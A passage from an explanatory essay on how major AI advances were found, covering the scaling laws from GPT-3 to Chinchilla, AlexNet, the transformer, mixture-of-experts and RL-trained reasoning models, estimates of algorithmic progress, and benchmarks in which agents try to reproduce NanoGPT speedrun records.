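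| October 2021 | Microsoft and Nvidia | MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| December 2021 | DeepMind | Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| March 2022 | DeepMind | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| April 2022 | Google | PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |

Google had been working on next-token chatbots since at least January 2020, when it described one called Meena. It showed a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but did not offer the public such a chatbot until March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google then merged its main AI group with DeepMind. In May 2022, nineteen months after LeCun's comparison with planes, Meta (formerly Facebook) published OPT-175B, a deliberate imitation of GPT-3. It released its LLaMA models in February 2023.

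Research groups started building large next-token models within months of GPT-3, but companies made them central to their plans only after ChatGPT had attracted millions of users.

### Chinchilla corrects the recipe

Most of the models in the table learned from about 300 billion tokens, regardless of size. Their developers were following GPT-3, which in turn followed a recommendation by Kaplan and colleagues to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." By their formula, a lab with 100 times as much compute should make its model 29 times as large and use only 3.5 times as much text.

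Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, checked this by training over 400 models. In one set of experiments they fixed the compute and varied the model's size, giving smaller models more text so that every run used the same number of operations. For each budget, they could then see which size gave the lowest loss. They also fitted a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, and the other two terms are penalties for too small a model and too little text. Making the model larger reduces only the first penalty, so at some point adding text helps more. They found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, so with 100 times the compute, the model should be 10 times as large and train on 10 times as much text.

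This comes to roughly 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, and at the usual six operations per parameter per token, GPT-3's compute would have been enough to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, so OpenAI had made its model more than three times too large for its compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the mistake partly to the learning rate, which labs lower during a training run, with much of the benefit coming near the end. Kaplan and colleagues planned every run for about 130 billion tokens and used measurements from partway through to estimate how well shorter runs would do. These estimates were too pessimistic, because a run planned to be short would already have lowered its learning rate by that point. The error was largest for large models on small budgets, which had barely started their schedules. Large models therefore looked worse than they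 should have on small budgets but not on big ones, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it really did.

Codex made a similar mistake in Prime Intellect's speed contest. But the mistake may not have been the main cause of the difference in results here. In 2024, Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced both sets of results and traced the difference to other details, including how Kaplan and colleagues had counted the last layer's compute and set up training for small models.

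The correction has held up well. DeepMind tested it by training Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3, and was cheaper to run. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) later found that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported implausibly small uncertainty for their fitted formula, but a corrected fit agreed with their other methods. Developers now often deliberately go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model with more training costs less to serve.

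For almost two years, several of the best-equipped labs copied a setting that wasted much of their compute. Finding the mistake took many training runs but no new theory. The largest fixed-compute experiments each used about 1/190 of the compute used to train Gopher.

### Which step was scarce?

The early demonstrations needed little enough compute for many groups to run them. The network with the sentiment unit took about 2,900 GPU-hours, roughly what each agent had in InnovationEval, and GPT-1 took about 5,800, both on much slower chips than today's. The signs of progress were also public. Anyone could read Baidu's curves in 2017 and GPT-2's in 2019, and the acknowledgments in the GPT-2 paper list ten Google employees who helped with the training infrastructure.

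Google and DeepMind could also have paid for a GPT-3 in 2019 if they had thought it the best use of their chips. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had used about 1,800 petaflop/s-days of compute in 2017, half of what GPT-3 later needed.

Engineering is a stronger candidate, since few organisations could split a model of this size over thousands of chips, and even Meta struggled to keep its OPT-175B training run going. A university group could not have built GPT-3 even if it believed in scaling. But several companies could have, and DeepMind very likely had the skills already, since it trained Gopher so soon after GPT-3.

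The remaining explanation is that OpenAI believed in scaling more than others did. In 2019, BERT was ahead on the tests most researchers cared about, and GPT-2 was useless for most practical purposes. OpenAI gave more weight to the loss curves, which were still falling. Others had seen the same curves and trained somewhat larger models, but OpenAI built one ten times as large as anyone else's of the same kind.

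One success can't show that OpenAI's researchers had better judgement than their rivals, only that someone had to bet on next-token prediction before the evidence was conclusive. OpenAI had also backed games and robots, and DeepMind believed in games at least as strongly as OpenAI believed in text. If GPT-3's loss had levelled off early, the same decision would now look stubborn.

The belief also rested partly on work that agents may soon do well. Training many small models, fitting a curve and extrapolating it is laborious, but each step has a clear result, and the same is true of the Chinchilla correction. Deciding what to measure was harder. An agent told in late 2018 to get the best score on GLUE would rightly have worked on BERT. Somebody had to decide that the loss of another model, which scored worse than BERT, was more important than the GLUE score.

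## How were other AI breakthroughs found?

OpenAI's bet on text was a single decision, so it can't show which research task is usually scarce. Four other breakthroughs went through the same six steps at very different speeds. Deep convolutional networks made computers good at recognising objects in photographs. The transformer is the design behind nearly every large language model. Mixture-of-experts lets developers make a model larger without increasing compute proportionally. Reinforcement learning for reasoning taught models to work through hard problems at length.

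### Convolutional networks waited for data and chips

A convolutional network scans every part of an image for the same small patterns, such as edges, and its later layers combine them into larger shapes. Reusing the patterns keeps the number of parameters low. Kunihiko Fukushima described such a network in 1980. By 1990, Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained one to read handwritten digits. They used backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error.

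The method took another 22 years to win on a large collection of photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes that success, and a preface to the 2017 reprint explains the delay. Deep networks needed far more labelled images and compute than anyone had in the 1980s, and many researchers wrongly concluded that such networks were too hard to train. Most vision experts designed their systems by hand instead. Around 2012, a leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

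The images came from a project that also went against conventional wisdom. Fei-Fei Li set out in 2006 to collect pictures for every noun in English, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history for the Computer History Museum. She paid online workers to label them, and by 2009 her ImageNet was several orders of magnitude larger than any earlier collection. From 2010 she ran a yearly contest with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. The compute came from graphics chips that Nvidia made for video games. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a programming system that let people use the chips for other kinds of calculation.

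Ilya Sutskever, a graduate student in Toronto, believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data. In 2011 he persuaded a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, to train one on ImageNet. Krizhevsky had already written fast code for running convolutional networks on graphics chips. He extended it to use two chips at once and spent a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom. Their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, later credited Sutskever with the idea and Krizhevsky with making it work.

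In the 2012 contest, a system could give five labels for each image, and its answer counted as wrong only if none of them was correct. The Toronto entry, now known as AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, but one network alone had an error rate of 18.2% and would still have won easily.

Little of the network was new. Its units passed on positive values unchanged and replaced negative ones with zero, a technique from 2010 that made a small test network learn six times as fast. The second chip made room for a larger network, which cut the error by 1.2 percentage points. A step that reduced a unit's output when neighbouring units had large outputs lowered the error by another 1.2 points, and a change to how the network summarised small regions lowered it by 0.3. On TasteVal's scale, the whole design would probably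 count as "composed" or "modified".

The final network also needed only 240 to 288 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what each agent had in InnovationEval, although its GPUs were far slower.

Others had the method too. A Swiss group led by Dan Cireşan trained a convolutional network, DanNet, on graphics chips and won four image contests with it in 2011. Those contests used smaller datasets, and most vision researchers did not change course. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that the field switched to deep networks within a year or two after ImageNet, and they call Li's dataset the "essential missing ingredient". Li's decision to build the dataset and Sutskever's decision to attempt it therefore mattered most, followed by Krizhevsky's year of engineering and tuning.

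### The transformer and faster training

In language research, the obstacle was speed. A recurrent network processes the words of a passage one at a time, in order, so adding processors does little to speed up a single passage. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to a recurrent translation network, which let it draw on the words of the original that mattered most for the next word of the translation. By 2016, researchers were also using attention to relate the words of a single text to one another, but nearly always alongside a recurrent network.

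Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent network altogether. In their design, the transformer, the model calculates three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another's key, the more of the other's value the model mixes into the first token:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of each query and key. Softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, so a chip can process every token of a passage at once during training.

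Dividing attention scores by √d keeps one token from getting almost all of the attention weight. When d is 64, the scores for random queries and keys have a standard deviation of 8. If two tokens score 8 and 0, softmax gives the first 99.97% of the weight. Small changes in the scores then barely change the weights, so the model learns slowly. Dividing by 8 reduces the scores to 1 and 0, which gives weights of 73% and 27%.

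Vaswani and colleagues tested many versions of the design on English-to-German translation. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. Their base model, with six layers and eight attention heads, scored 25.8.

| Change to the base model | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One attention head | 24.9 |
| 32 attention heads | 25.4 |
| Queries and keys a quarter as long | 25.1 |
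| Two layers | 23.7 |
| Half the width | 24.5 |
| Twice the width | 26.0 |
| No dropout (switching off random units during training) | 24.6 |
| No label smoothing (training the model to be slightly less certain) | 25.3 |
| Learned codes for word order instead of fixed ones | 25.7 |

Using several attention heads instead of one added 0.9 points, less than dropout, which already existed. The number of layers mattered most. But none of these tests replaced attention with a recurrent network, so they don't measure the effect of the main idea, dropping recurrence. The evidence for that comes from comparisons with other systems. On the standard test set, a larger transformer scored 28.4. The best earlier result was 26.36, from a combination of several models that had used more than three times as much training compute. The base model scored 27.3 after 12 hours on eight GPUs, or 96 GPU-hours.

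A footnote in "Attention Is All You Need" gives an unusually clear record of who did what. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with attention. Noam Shazeer proposed scaled attention, multiple attention heads and the codes for word order. Niki Parmar built and tested "countless model variants", while Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez spent long days on a new code library that sped up the project. The transformer needed new ideas more than AlexNet did, but finding a version that worked well also took many experiments.

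The transformer was adopted very quickly. OpenAI built GPT-1 on it a year later, and Google followed with BERT. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) calls the transformer the dominant approach in language processing. The whole process took about four years, counting from Bahdanau's attention. Everything needed from outside the field already existed. Other groups were trying to solve the same problem with convolutional networks, so somebody would probably have found a faster replacement for recurrence soon, though perhaps not as good a one. Tests took hours or days, researchers already agreed on how to score them, and anyone who switched to the transformer saved training time at once. The speedrun contest that produced Muon had the same advantages, so this is the kind of discovery that agents could most easily practise.

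### Mixture-of-experts and the problems of scale

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Moonshot's Kimi K2 is one example. The router gives each expert a probability, and the layer's output is:

y = Σ pᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the token, pᵢ is the probability of expert i, and Eᵢ is that expert's output. The sum covers only the chosen experts, so the others need no computation.

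*A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) traces mixture-of-experts models to Robert Jacobs and colleagues in 1991, when each expert was an entire network. In 2013, David Eigen and colleagues put layers of experts inside a larger network, but they ran every expert on every input, which saved no compute.

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, listed the reasons earlier attempts to run only part of a network had produced disappointing results. Graphics chips are fast at arithmetic but slow at choosing between branches of a program. They also work best on large batches, and routing splits each batch among parts of the network called experts. If 1,024 tokens each go to 4 of 256 experts, the average expert receives only 16. Tokens also have to travel between chips, over connections much slower than the chips themselves.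 Keeping the experts in balance can require extra terms in the training objective. The earlier studies had also used at most 600,000 images, too few to train a model with billions of parameters.

Shazeer and colleagues pooled the tokens from all the chips before passing them to the experts, made the experts larger, and trained on hundreds of millions of words. The router kept choosing the same few experts, which then trained faster and were chosen even more, so the team added a penalty for uneven use. With about the same compute per word, a model with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) than ordinary models. The team's largest model had 137 billion parameters, nearly as many as GPT-3 had three years later, but it did worse than smaller ones.

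This was good evidence that the method worked at scale, but little happened for the next three years. Fedus and colleagues describe follow-up research as "relatively dormant", because attention had turned to the transformer. Shazeer had helped create both methods within five months. In the transformer paper, the mixture-of-experts model scored 26.03 on German translation, well behind the transformer's 28.4. The transformer was simpler and gave better results at once, so it displaced a method that needed much more engineering.

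In 2020, Google researchers combined mixture-of-experts with the Transformer in GShard, a 600-billion-parameter translation model. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) blamed the slow adoption of mixture-of-experts on its complexity, the communication between chips and unstable training. Shazeer and colleagues had conjectured in 2017 that a router must send each token to at least two experts to learn which is better. The 2021 paper showed that one was enough, which reduced both computation and communication.

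Its penalty for uneven use is a good example of the engineering involved:

penalty = α · N · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert. The constant α was 0.01. With 128 experts, the formula without α equals 1 if the experts are perfectly balanced and 128 if the router sends every token to the same expert with full confidence.

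Another fault came from training in a 16-bit number format, which was 20% faster than 32-bit training but made the model's error diverge. Using 32 bits only inside the router fixed this and kept the speed. With these changes, the best versions reached the same quality as an ordinary model up to seven times as fast on the same chips.

There were still reasons to doubt mixture-of-experts. A version with 1.6 trillion parameters learned to predict text four times as efficiently but, after fine-tuning, did poorly on tests that required reasoning. In 2022, Aidan Clark and colleagues fitted scaling curves which implied that the method would stop helping once the equivalent ordinary model had about 900 billion parameters. They had trained every model on 130 billion tokens, and Fedus and colleagues suggested repeating the analysis with more text, in light of Chinchilla. A lab that trusted the curves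 could have dismissed a method that its rivals later used for their best models.

Meta was still avoiding the mixture-of-experts method in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the company chose an ordinary design, which uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, to make training as stable as possible. That was sensible for such an expensive run, and the result was roughly as good as GPT-4. But Google had announced a mixture-of-experts version of Gemini that February, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used the method for DeepSeek-V3 in December. Meta switched with Llama 4 in 2025, as *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) describes.

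Adoption came roughly 33 years after the original idea and seven years after the first large demonstration. Early on, researchers lacked the data and chips to benefit from huge models. After 2017, the idea was public and its advantage was measurable, so most of the remaining delay came from the difficulty of keeping the router balanced, the chips busy and the training stable at scale.

### Reasoning needed a strong base model

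For Llama 3, Meta also avoided more complex forms of reinforcement learning, which it considered less stable and harder to scale. Two months later, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model.

Researchers had already tried using models' own attempts to teach them to reason. In *STaR*, Zelikman and colleagues (2022) had a model solve problems step by step and kept the reasoning that led to right answers. When an answer was wrong, they showed the model the right one and asked for reasoning that would reach it. They then trained the model on both kinds of reasoning and repeated the process. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) points out that this method requires a way to check answers but no reasoning written by people.

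The gains were modest. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that the method raised the score of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, from 5.8% to 10.7%. The method failed completely with GPT-2, even on arithmetic. Zelikman and colleagues concluded that the starting model must already be able to reason a little.

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^16. For a weak model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, this is 1.6%, so nearly all of the compute is spent on attempts that provide nothing to reinforce. For a model with a 20% chance per attempt, it is 97%. But if a question has only two possible answers, a model will be right half the time by luck and then learn from bad reasoning.

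OpenAI released o1 without publishing its training method. Four months later, DeepSeek described its own method in detail. For an experimental model called R1-Zero, it took DeepSeek-V3's base model, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, and trained it with reinforcement learning without first showing it any examples of good reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, reports that the rewards came from simple rules. A program compared each answer with the known one or ran the model's code, and also checked that the reasoning was in the required format.

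R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek fixed this in the version meant for public use. It first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next it selected the model's best answers, mixed them with other material such as writing tasks, and trained on the result. A last round of reinforcement learning made the model more helpful and less likely to cause harm. Each stage used a known technique, and the main challenge was finding an order that removed the faults while keeping the reasoning.

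Several other groups released reasoning models at about the same time as DeepSeek. Moonshot published one the same month, and Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Alibaba had released theirs by the end of March 2025. OpenAI's o1 had already shown everyone that the approach worked, so these were not all independent discoveries. But the company had not told the other groups how to do it, and four months is a short time to find a method, run it at scale and write it up, so most of what they needed must already have been available.

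General adoption came about three years after STaR. The clearest change in that time was better base models, though other things may also have been missing. GPT-4 finished training in 2022 and could already solve many mathematics problems. The same method might have worked on it in 2023 if a lab had spent enough compute, but we can't tell from the public record. If it would have worked, the bottleneck for a year or more was deciding to retry, at a much larger scale, a method that had given small gains before.

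### The four cases compared

The last row of this table is a judgement about which of the four candidate tasks each case demanded most.

| | Convolutional networks | Transformer | Mixture-of-experts | Reasoning by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 1980 | Attention, 2014 | 1991 | 2022 |
| Small demonstration | Handwritten digits, by 1990 | Attention within one text, 2016 | Layers of experts, 2013 | STaR, 2022 |
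| Evidence of gains with scale | 2012 | 2017 | 2017 | 2024 |
| Decision to pay for a large run | Two students, 2011 | Hardly needed, as tests took days | Google, by 2020 | OpenAI, by 2024 |
| Engineering | Code for two graphics chips, a year of tuning | Faster training library | Routing, balance, number formats | Stages that keep reasoning readable (DeepSeek) |
| Adoption | 2013–2014 | 2018 | 2024–2025 | 2025 |
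| Years from idea to adoption | About 33 | About 4 | About 33 | About 3 |
| Missing meanwhile | Labelled images, fast chips | A design that worked without recurrence | Large datasets, efficient routing, stable training | Strong base models |
| Tasks most needed | Choosing problems, scale-up | New ideas, choosing experiments | Scale-up | Choosing problems, scale-up |

In three of the four cases, the central idea had been public for years before anyone made it work at scale. That makes the lack of inventions in TasteVal look less serious, since a system that could only combine and adapt known methods might still have produced AlexNet or DeepSeek-R1. But in each case, much had already been invented before the point where the table starts counting. AlexNet and every later case depended on backpropagation, for example. If nobody invented anything new, the field would eventually run out of methods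 to combine.

The long waits also make it harder to decide when to abandon a project. An agent that gave up on using neural networks to recognize photographs in 1990, or on self-taught reasoning with GPT-2, would have been right at the time, but wrong to treat the failure as permanent. A lab could have agents repeat old failed experiments whenever chips or base models improved, which would automate a useful part of problem selection. The agents would need to run each experiment more than once, though. Krizhevsky retrained his network for a year before it beat the competition, so a quick retest might well have rejected it.

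Two people appear repeatedly in this history. Sutskever pushed for AlexNet, then co-founded OpenAI and worked on its early language models. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 mixture-of-experts paper, the transformer paper and *Switch Transformers*. This is some evidence that research taste is a lasting skill, because the same people would rarely succeed so often by luck alone. But early success also brought both of them better colleagues and more compute, which gave them more chances to succeed again.

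Even Shazeer and Hinton have guessed wrong. In early 2017, Shazeer and his colleagues suspected that putting experts inside recurrent networks would produce more powerful models. Within months, his own work on the transformer made recurrent networks much less important. Hinton's capsule networks, which he proposed that year to overcome weaknesses in convolutional networks, never replaced them.

Such failures are easy to miss, and this section includes all four cases because they succeeded. In 1995, convolutional networks looked much like many other neglected methods that are still neglected today. Measuring how well researchers choose methods that will succeed would require a list of every bet of similar size from the same years, and no such list exists.

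The dates for recent cases are also uncertain. OpenAI has not said when it began the work that led to o1, or how many approaches failed first. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's design, but press reports that year described the model as a mixture-of-experts. If those reports were right, OpenAI had adopted that method while Meta was still planning to do without it.

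## Has AI progress come from a few big ideas or many small ones?

We can't tell from the transformer and other famous cases how much the hundreds of smaller improvements from the same years contributed. If those improvements made up most of the progress, agents that tune and combine known methods could already supply much of what a lab needs. But the lab would still depend on whoever comes up with the next big idea if most of the progress came from a few such ideas.

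### How to measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is improvement that comes from better methods instead of more chips. Researchers usually measure it as the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If that compute halves every h months, a result that once needed C₀ will need this much after t months:

C = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that matching AlexNet at image recognition took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. The compute required therefore halved about every 15 months.

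Language models seem to have improved faster. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If a model takes 1,000 GPU-hours to train, their central estimate implies that a lab could match it three years later with 51. The ends of the interval imply 4 and 175 GPU-hours.

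Later work hasn't narrowed this range. Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, found estimates of yearly gains from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The 2024 study assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill, co-author of the study of labour and compute, argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times lower. Ho's best guess is a tenfold gain per year, counting post-training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

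Estimates that agree may not support one another, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues this about three estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Two are for the cost of training a model, and the third is for the cost of running one.

### Taking the improvements out again

Ho and colleagues' results imply that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, but they don't show which changes caused the fall. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the causes by removing known improvements from a small modern transformer and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. They tested the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the way the model encodes word order, the function each unit applies to its input, and normalisation,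 which keeps the values inside the network in a steady range.

Most of these changes gave less than a 2× gain, and the common learning-rate schedules hardly differed. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching from a recurrent network to a transformer, would give 21.7×, but the gains overlapped, and all the changes together gave only 7.9×. With generous allowances for mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, the total came to 76×, far below 22,000×.

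Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and recurrent networks of several sizes. The recurrent network needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale, and they extrapolated this trend to the training budgets of 2023. They also calculated the gain from Chinchilla's correction, which is to increase the model and its training text at the same rate. The old and new recipes are about equally efficient within the range that Kaplan and colleagues had tested, and Chinchilla's is more efficient only in larger runs.

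| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of model and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at every size | 2.6× | 12% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply, so a 4× gain counts twice as much as a 2× gain. The total gain is about 3,360×, and two changes account for 88% of it on this log scale.

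This total still differs from Ho and colleagues' figure by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest the gap could come from better data, better tokens, errors in their extrapolation, or many small innovations they didn't test. The unexplained factor is larger than the one in the bottom row of the table, so small improvements may have contributed much more than 12%.

The 352× figure is also uncertain because it is extrapolated from experiments whose largest models had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. Over that range, an error of 0.05 in the exponent for the advantage's growth would change the result by a factor of about 1.8. The general finding that the transformer gains more from scale is more reliable than the 352× figure.

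If it's right, some of what researchers have called algorithmic progress came from buying chips. Suppose a lab invents nothing after the transformer and trains a larger one each year. The transformer's advantage over a recurrent network with the same budget grows every year, so researchers who use recurrent networks as the baseline will measure steady progress in methods. Gundlach and colleagues show this with mixture-of-experts transformers, whose measured efficiency rises by about 63% a year against recurrent networks but stays at about 2× against ordinary transformers.

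### The contribution of better data

Training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test, may explain much of the progress that they couldn't. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Models trained on the newest text needed 12.0 times less compute than those trained on the oldest to reach the same benchmark scores, while models trained with the newest recipe needed only 3.7 times less than those trained with the oldest.

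Most of the gain in data came from scraping more of the web and filtering it better. One filter uses a small model trained to predict which pages will improve results. No single idea behind this work is as famous as the transformer. A lab can test each filter by training a model on the pages it keeps. Patel and Han credit the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with observing that automated researchers could do much of this work by trial and error.

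But their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, and careful filtering helps small models most. Patel and Han also warn against dismissing the work on recipes. Much of that work made larger runs possible by keeping them stable or fitting them into memory, a benefit their measure doesn't count.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach's follow-up, suggests that part of the apparent gain came from using data better. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same pages many times, whereas later copies of the model were trained on far more text in a single pass. Gundlach guesses that improving the quality of the text, without increasing the amount, contributed a factor of 2 to 4 over the period.

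### How much compute did the discoveries need?

An idea that helps a great deal at full scale may still take little compute to discover. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half used no more compute than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2, and about half could have run on eight H100 chips.

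The transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, including all the versions its developers compared. A modern chip doing 400 trillion operations a second could do that in 28 hours, less than a single TasteVal run. Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no compute, often because they do the same calculation faster, so a team only has to check that the answer hasn't changed. Some of these still need many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory among chips, needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

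These figures leave out failed experiments, unpublished discoveries at closed labs, and most of the later work of showing that a method holds up in large models. For Muon, that later work took far more compute than setting the contest record. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold each year. If that continued, the typical one in 2028 would use 10²⁴ operations, a third of the compute for Kimi K2's full training run.

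Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, concludes that limits on compute alone wouldn't dramatically slow algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues are less sure. The transformer did well in its first small tests, but another method could do worse than its rivals in every small test and still be better at scale, and nobody would know until someone tried it in a large run. A list of past successes contains few such methods, because researchers would usually have dropped them.

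### Is AI "rarely advanced" by eureka moments?

In its account of AI building itself, Anthropic says that AI rarely advances through "eureka!" moments such as the transformer or mixture-of-experts, which come years apart. In between, people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic says that Claude now excels at this kind of work.

The view that AI progress comes from many small ideas is plainly right about the number of advances. It is also not new. Hernandez and Brown quote a 2013 survey by Katja Grace, which found that progress in areas such as chess and physics simulation tended to be incremental and fairly smooth. Grace warned that areas with good measurements may not be typical.

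METR (2026) sorted the 77 records in the NanoGPT speedrun, with help from Claude Code, by how obvious each idea was and where it came from. Together the records made training 31 times faster, and shallow and moderate ideas alone made it about 21 times faster. Imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ones 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest only 1.6. About a quarter of the records relied on an invention, but inventions account for only about a seventh of the gain, again measured in logarithms. Muon alone accounts for roughly half of that seventh.

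However, someone else still had to invent the "imported" changes. One early record got a 30% speed-up from a newly released attention library, which was easy to adopt but must have been much harder to write. The contest also began with a transformer, and it fixes the target, the training text and roughly the model's size, so an idea that helps only large models can't set a record. Gundlach found no speedrun change that clearly gains much from scale, and estimates progress at this small size at about 1.6-fold a year since 2019.

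At frontier scale, by contrast, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer, one of Anthropic's two examples of a eureka moment, supplied 72% of the gain they could reconstruct. The other example, mixture-of-experts, contributed a gain of only about 2×. The record supports the claim that big ideas are rare, but it is evidence against concluding that progress could do without them.

Anthropic has a reasonable reply, though. The transformer gave a gain of perhaps 77× at 2017 levels of compute and 352× at 2023 levels, and the difference came from six years of scaling up and fixing faults. Other groups would probably have replaced recurrence before long, so the 352× also overstates what would have been lost without the transformer paper. Agents that do only incremental work could keep making gains from scaling and fixing faults as long as the supply of chips continues and the design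 keeps scaling. But Anthropic concedes that progress might stall until someone finds a successor to the transformer.

### Sutton's and Hooker's readings

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks human cleverness gets too much credit for AI progress. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises the argument of his 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson": researchers repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge into AI systems, but breakthroughs more often came from simple methods that could use more compute. The numbers fit this fairly well. Over roughly a decade, the compute behind leading language models grew about ten-million-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues attribute to better methods. The most valuable of those methods was the one that made the best use of extra compute.

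Sara Hooker, then at Google, read the same history differently. In "The Hardware Lottery" (2020), she argued that an idea can win because it suits the chips and software of its day rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks went decades without suitable chips. Hinton's capsule networks may have been held back in the same way, since they rely on operations that current chips do slowly.

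Both readings explain why the transformer succeeded, because it consists mostly of matrix multiplication. But on Sutton's reading, most of the methods that failed did so because they couldn't turn compute into results, while on Hooker's, many were never tested fairly.

Some evidence supports Hooker. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale recurrent networks, while transformers have had years of careful tuning. They also note that researchers long believed a simple optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, was much worse than Adam (the basis of AdamW) for training transformers, but a later study found only a small gap when both used the right settings. This doesn't prove that a neglected method would have won, but agents could help test this. Retuning an old method at several sizes is long, dull work with a clear score, and agents are already good at writing the faster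 chip code that an unfashionable method may lack.

### Rerunning history with AI

Another way to use the record is to put an AI system where the discoverers once stood. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave agents the code for one NanoGPT record and asked them to reach the next, for 19 successive steps. They scored the share of the human improvement that the agent recovered:

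share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − next record's time)

If people cut a 10-minute run to 8 minutes and the agent cuts it to 9, the agent has recovered half of the speedup. Without hints, the agents recovered less than 20% on average. Even with pseudocode, a description in words and a short paper explaining the change, the best agent, built on OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered 46%. Some of DeepSeek-R1's programs got slower when it had a hint, apparently because it tried a complicated change and introduced bugs.

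In a further test, o3-mini had to build each step on its own previous code. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third. Agents that can't reliably reproduce an advance will have trouble building further advances on it, even if they have many ideas.

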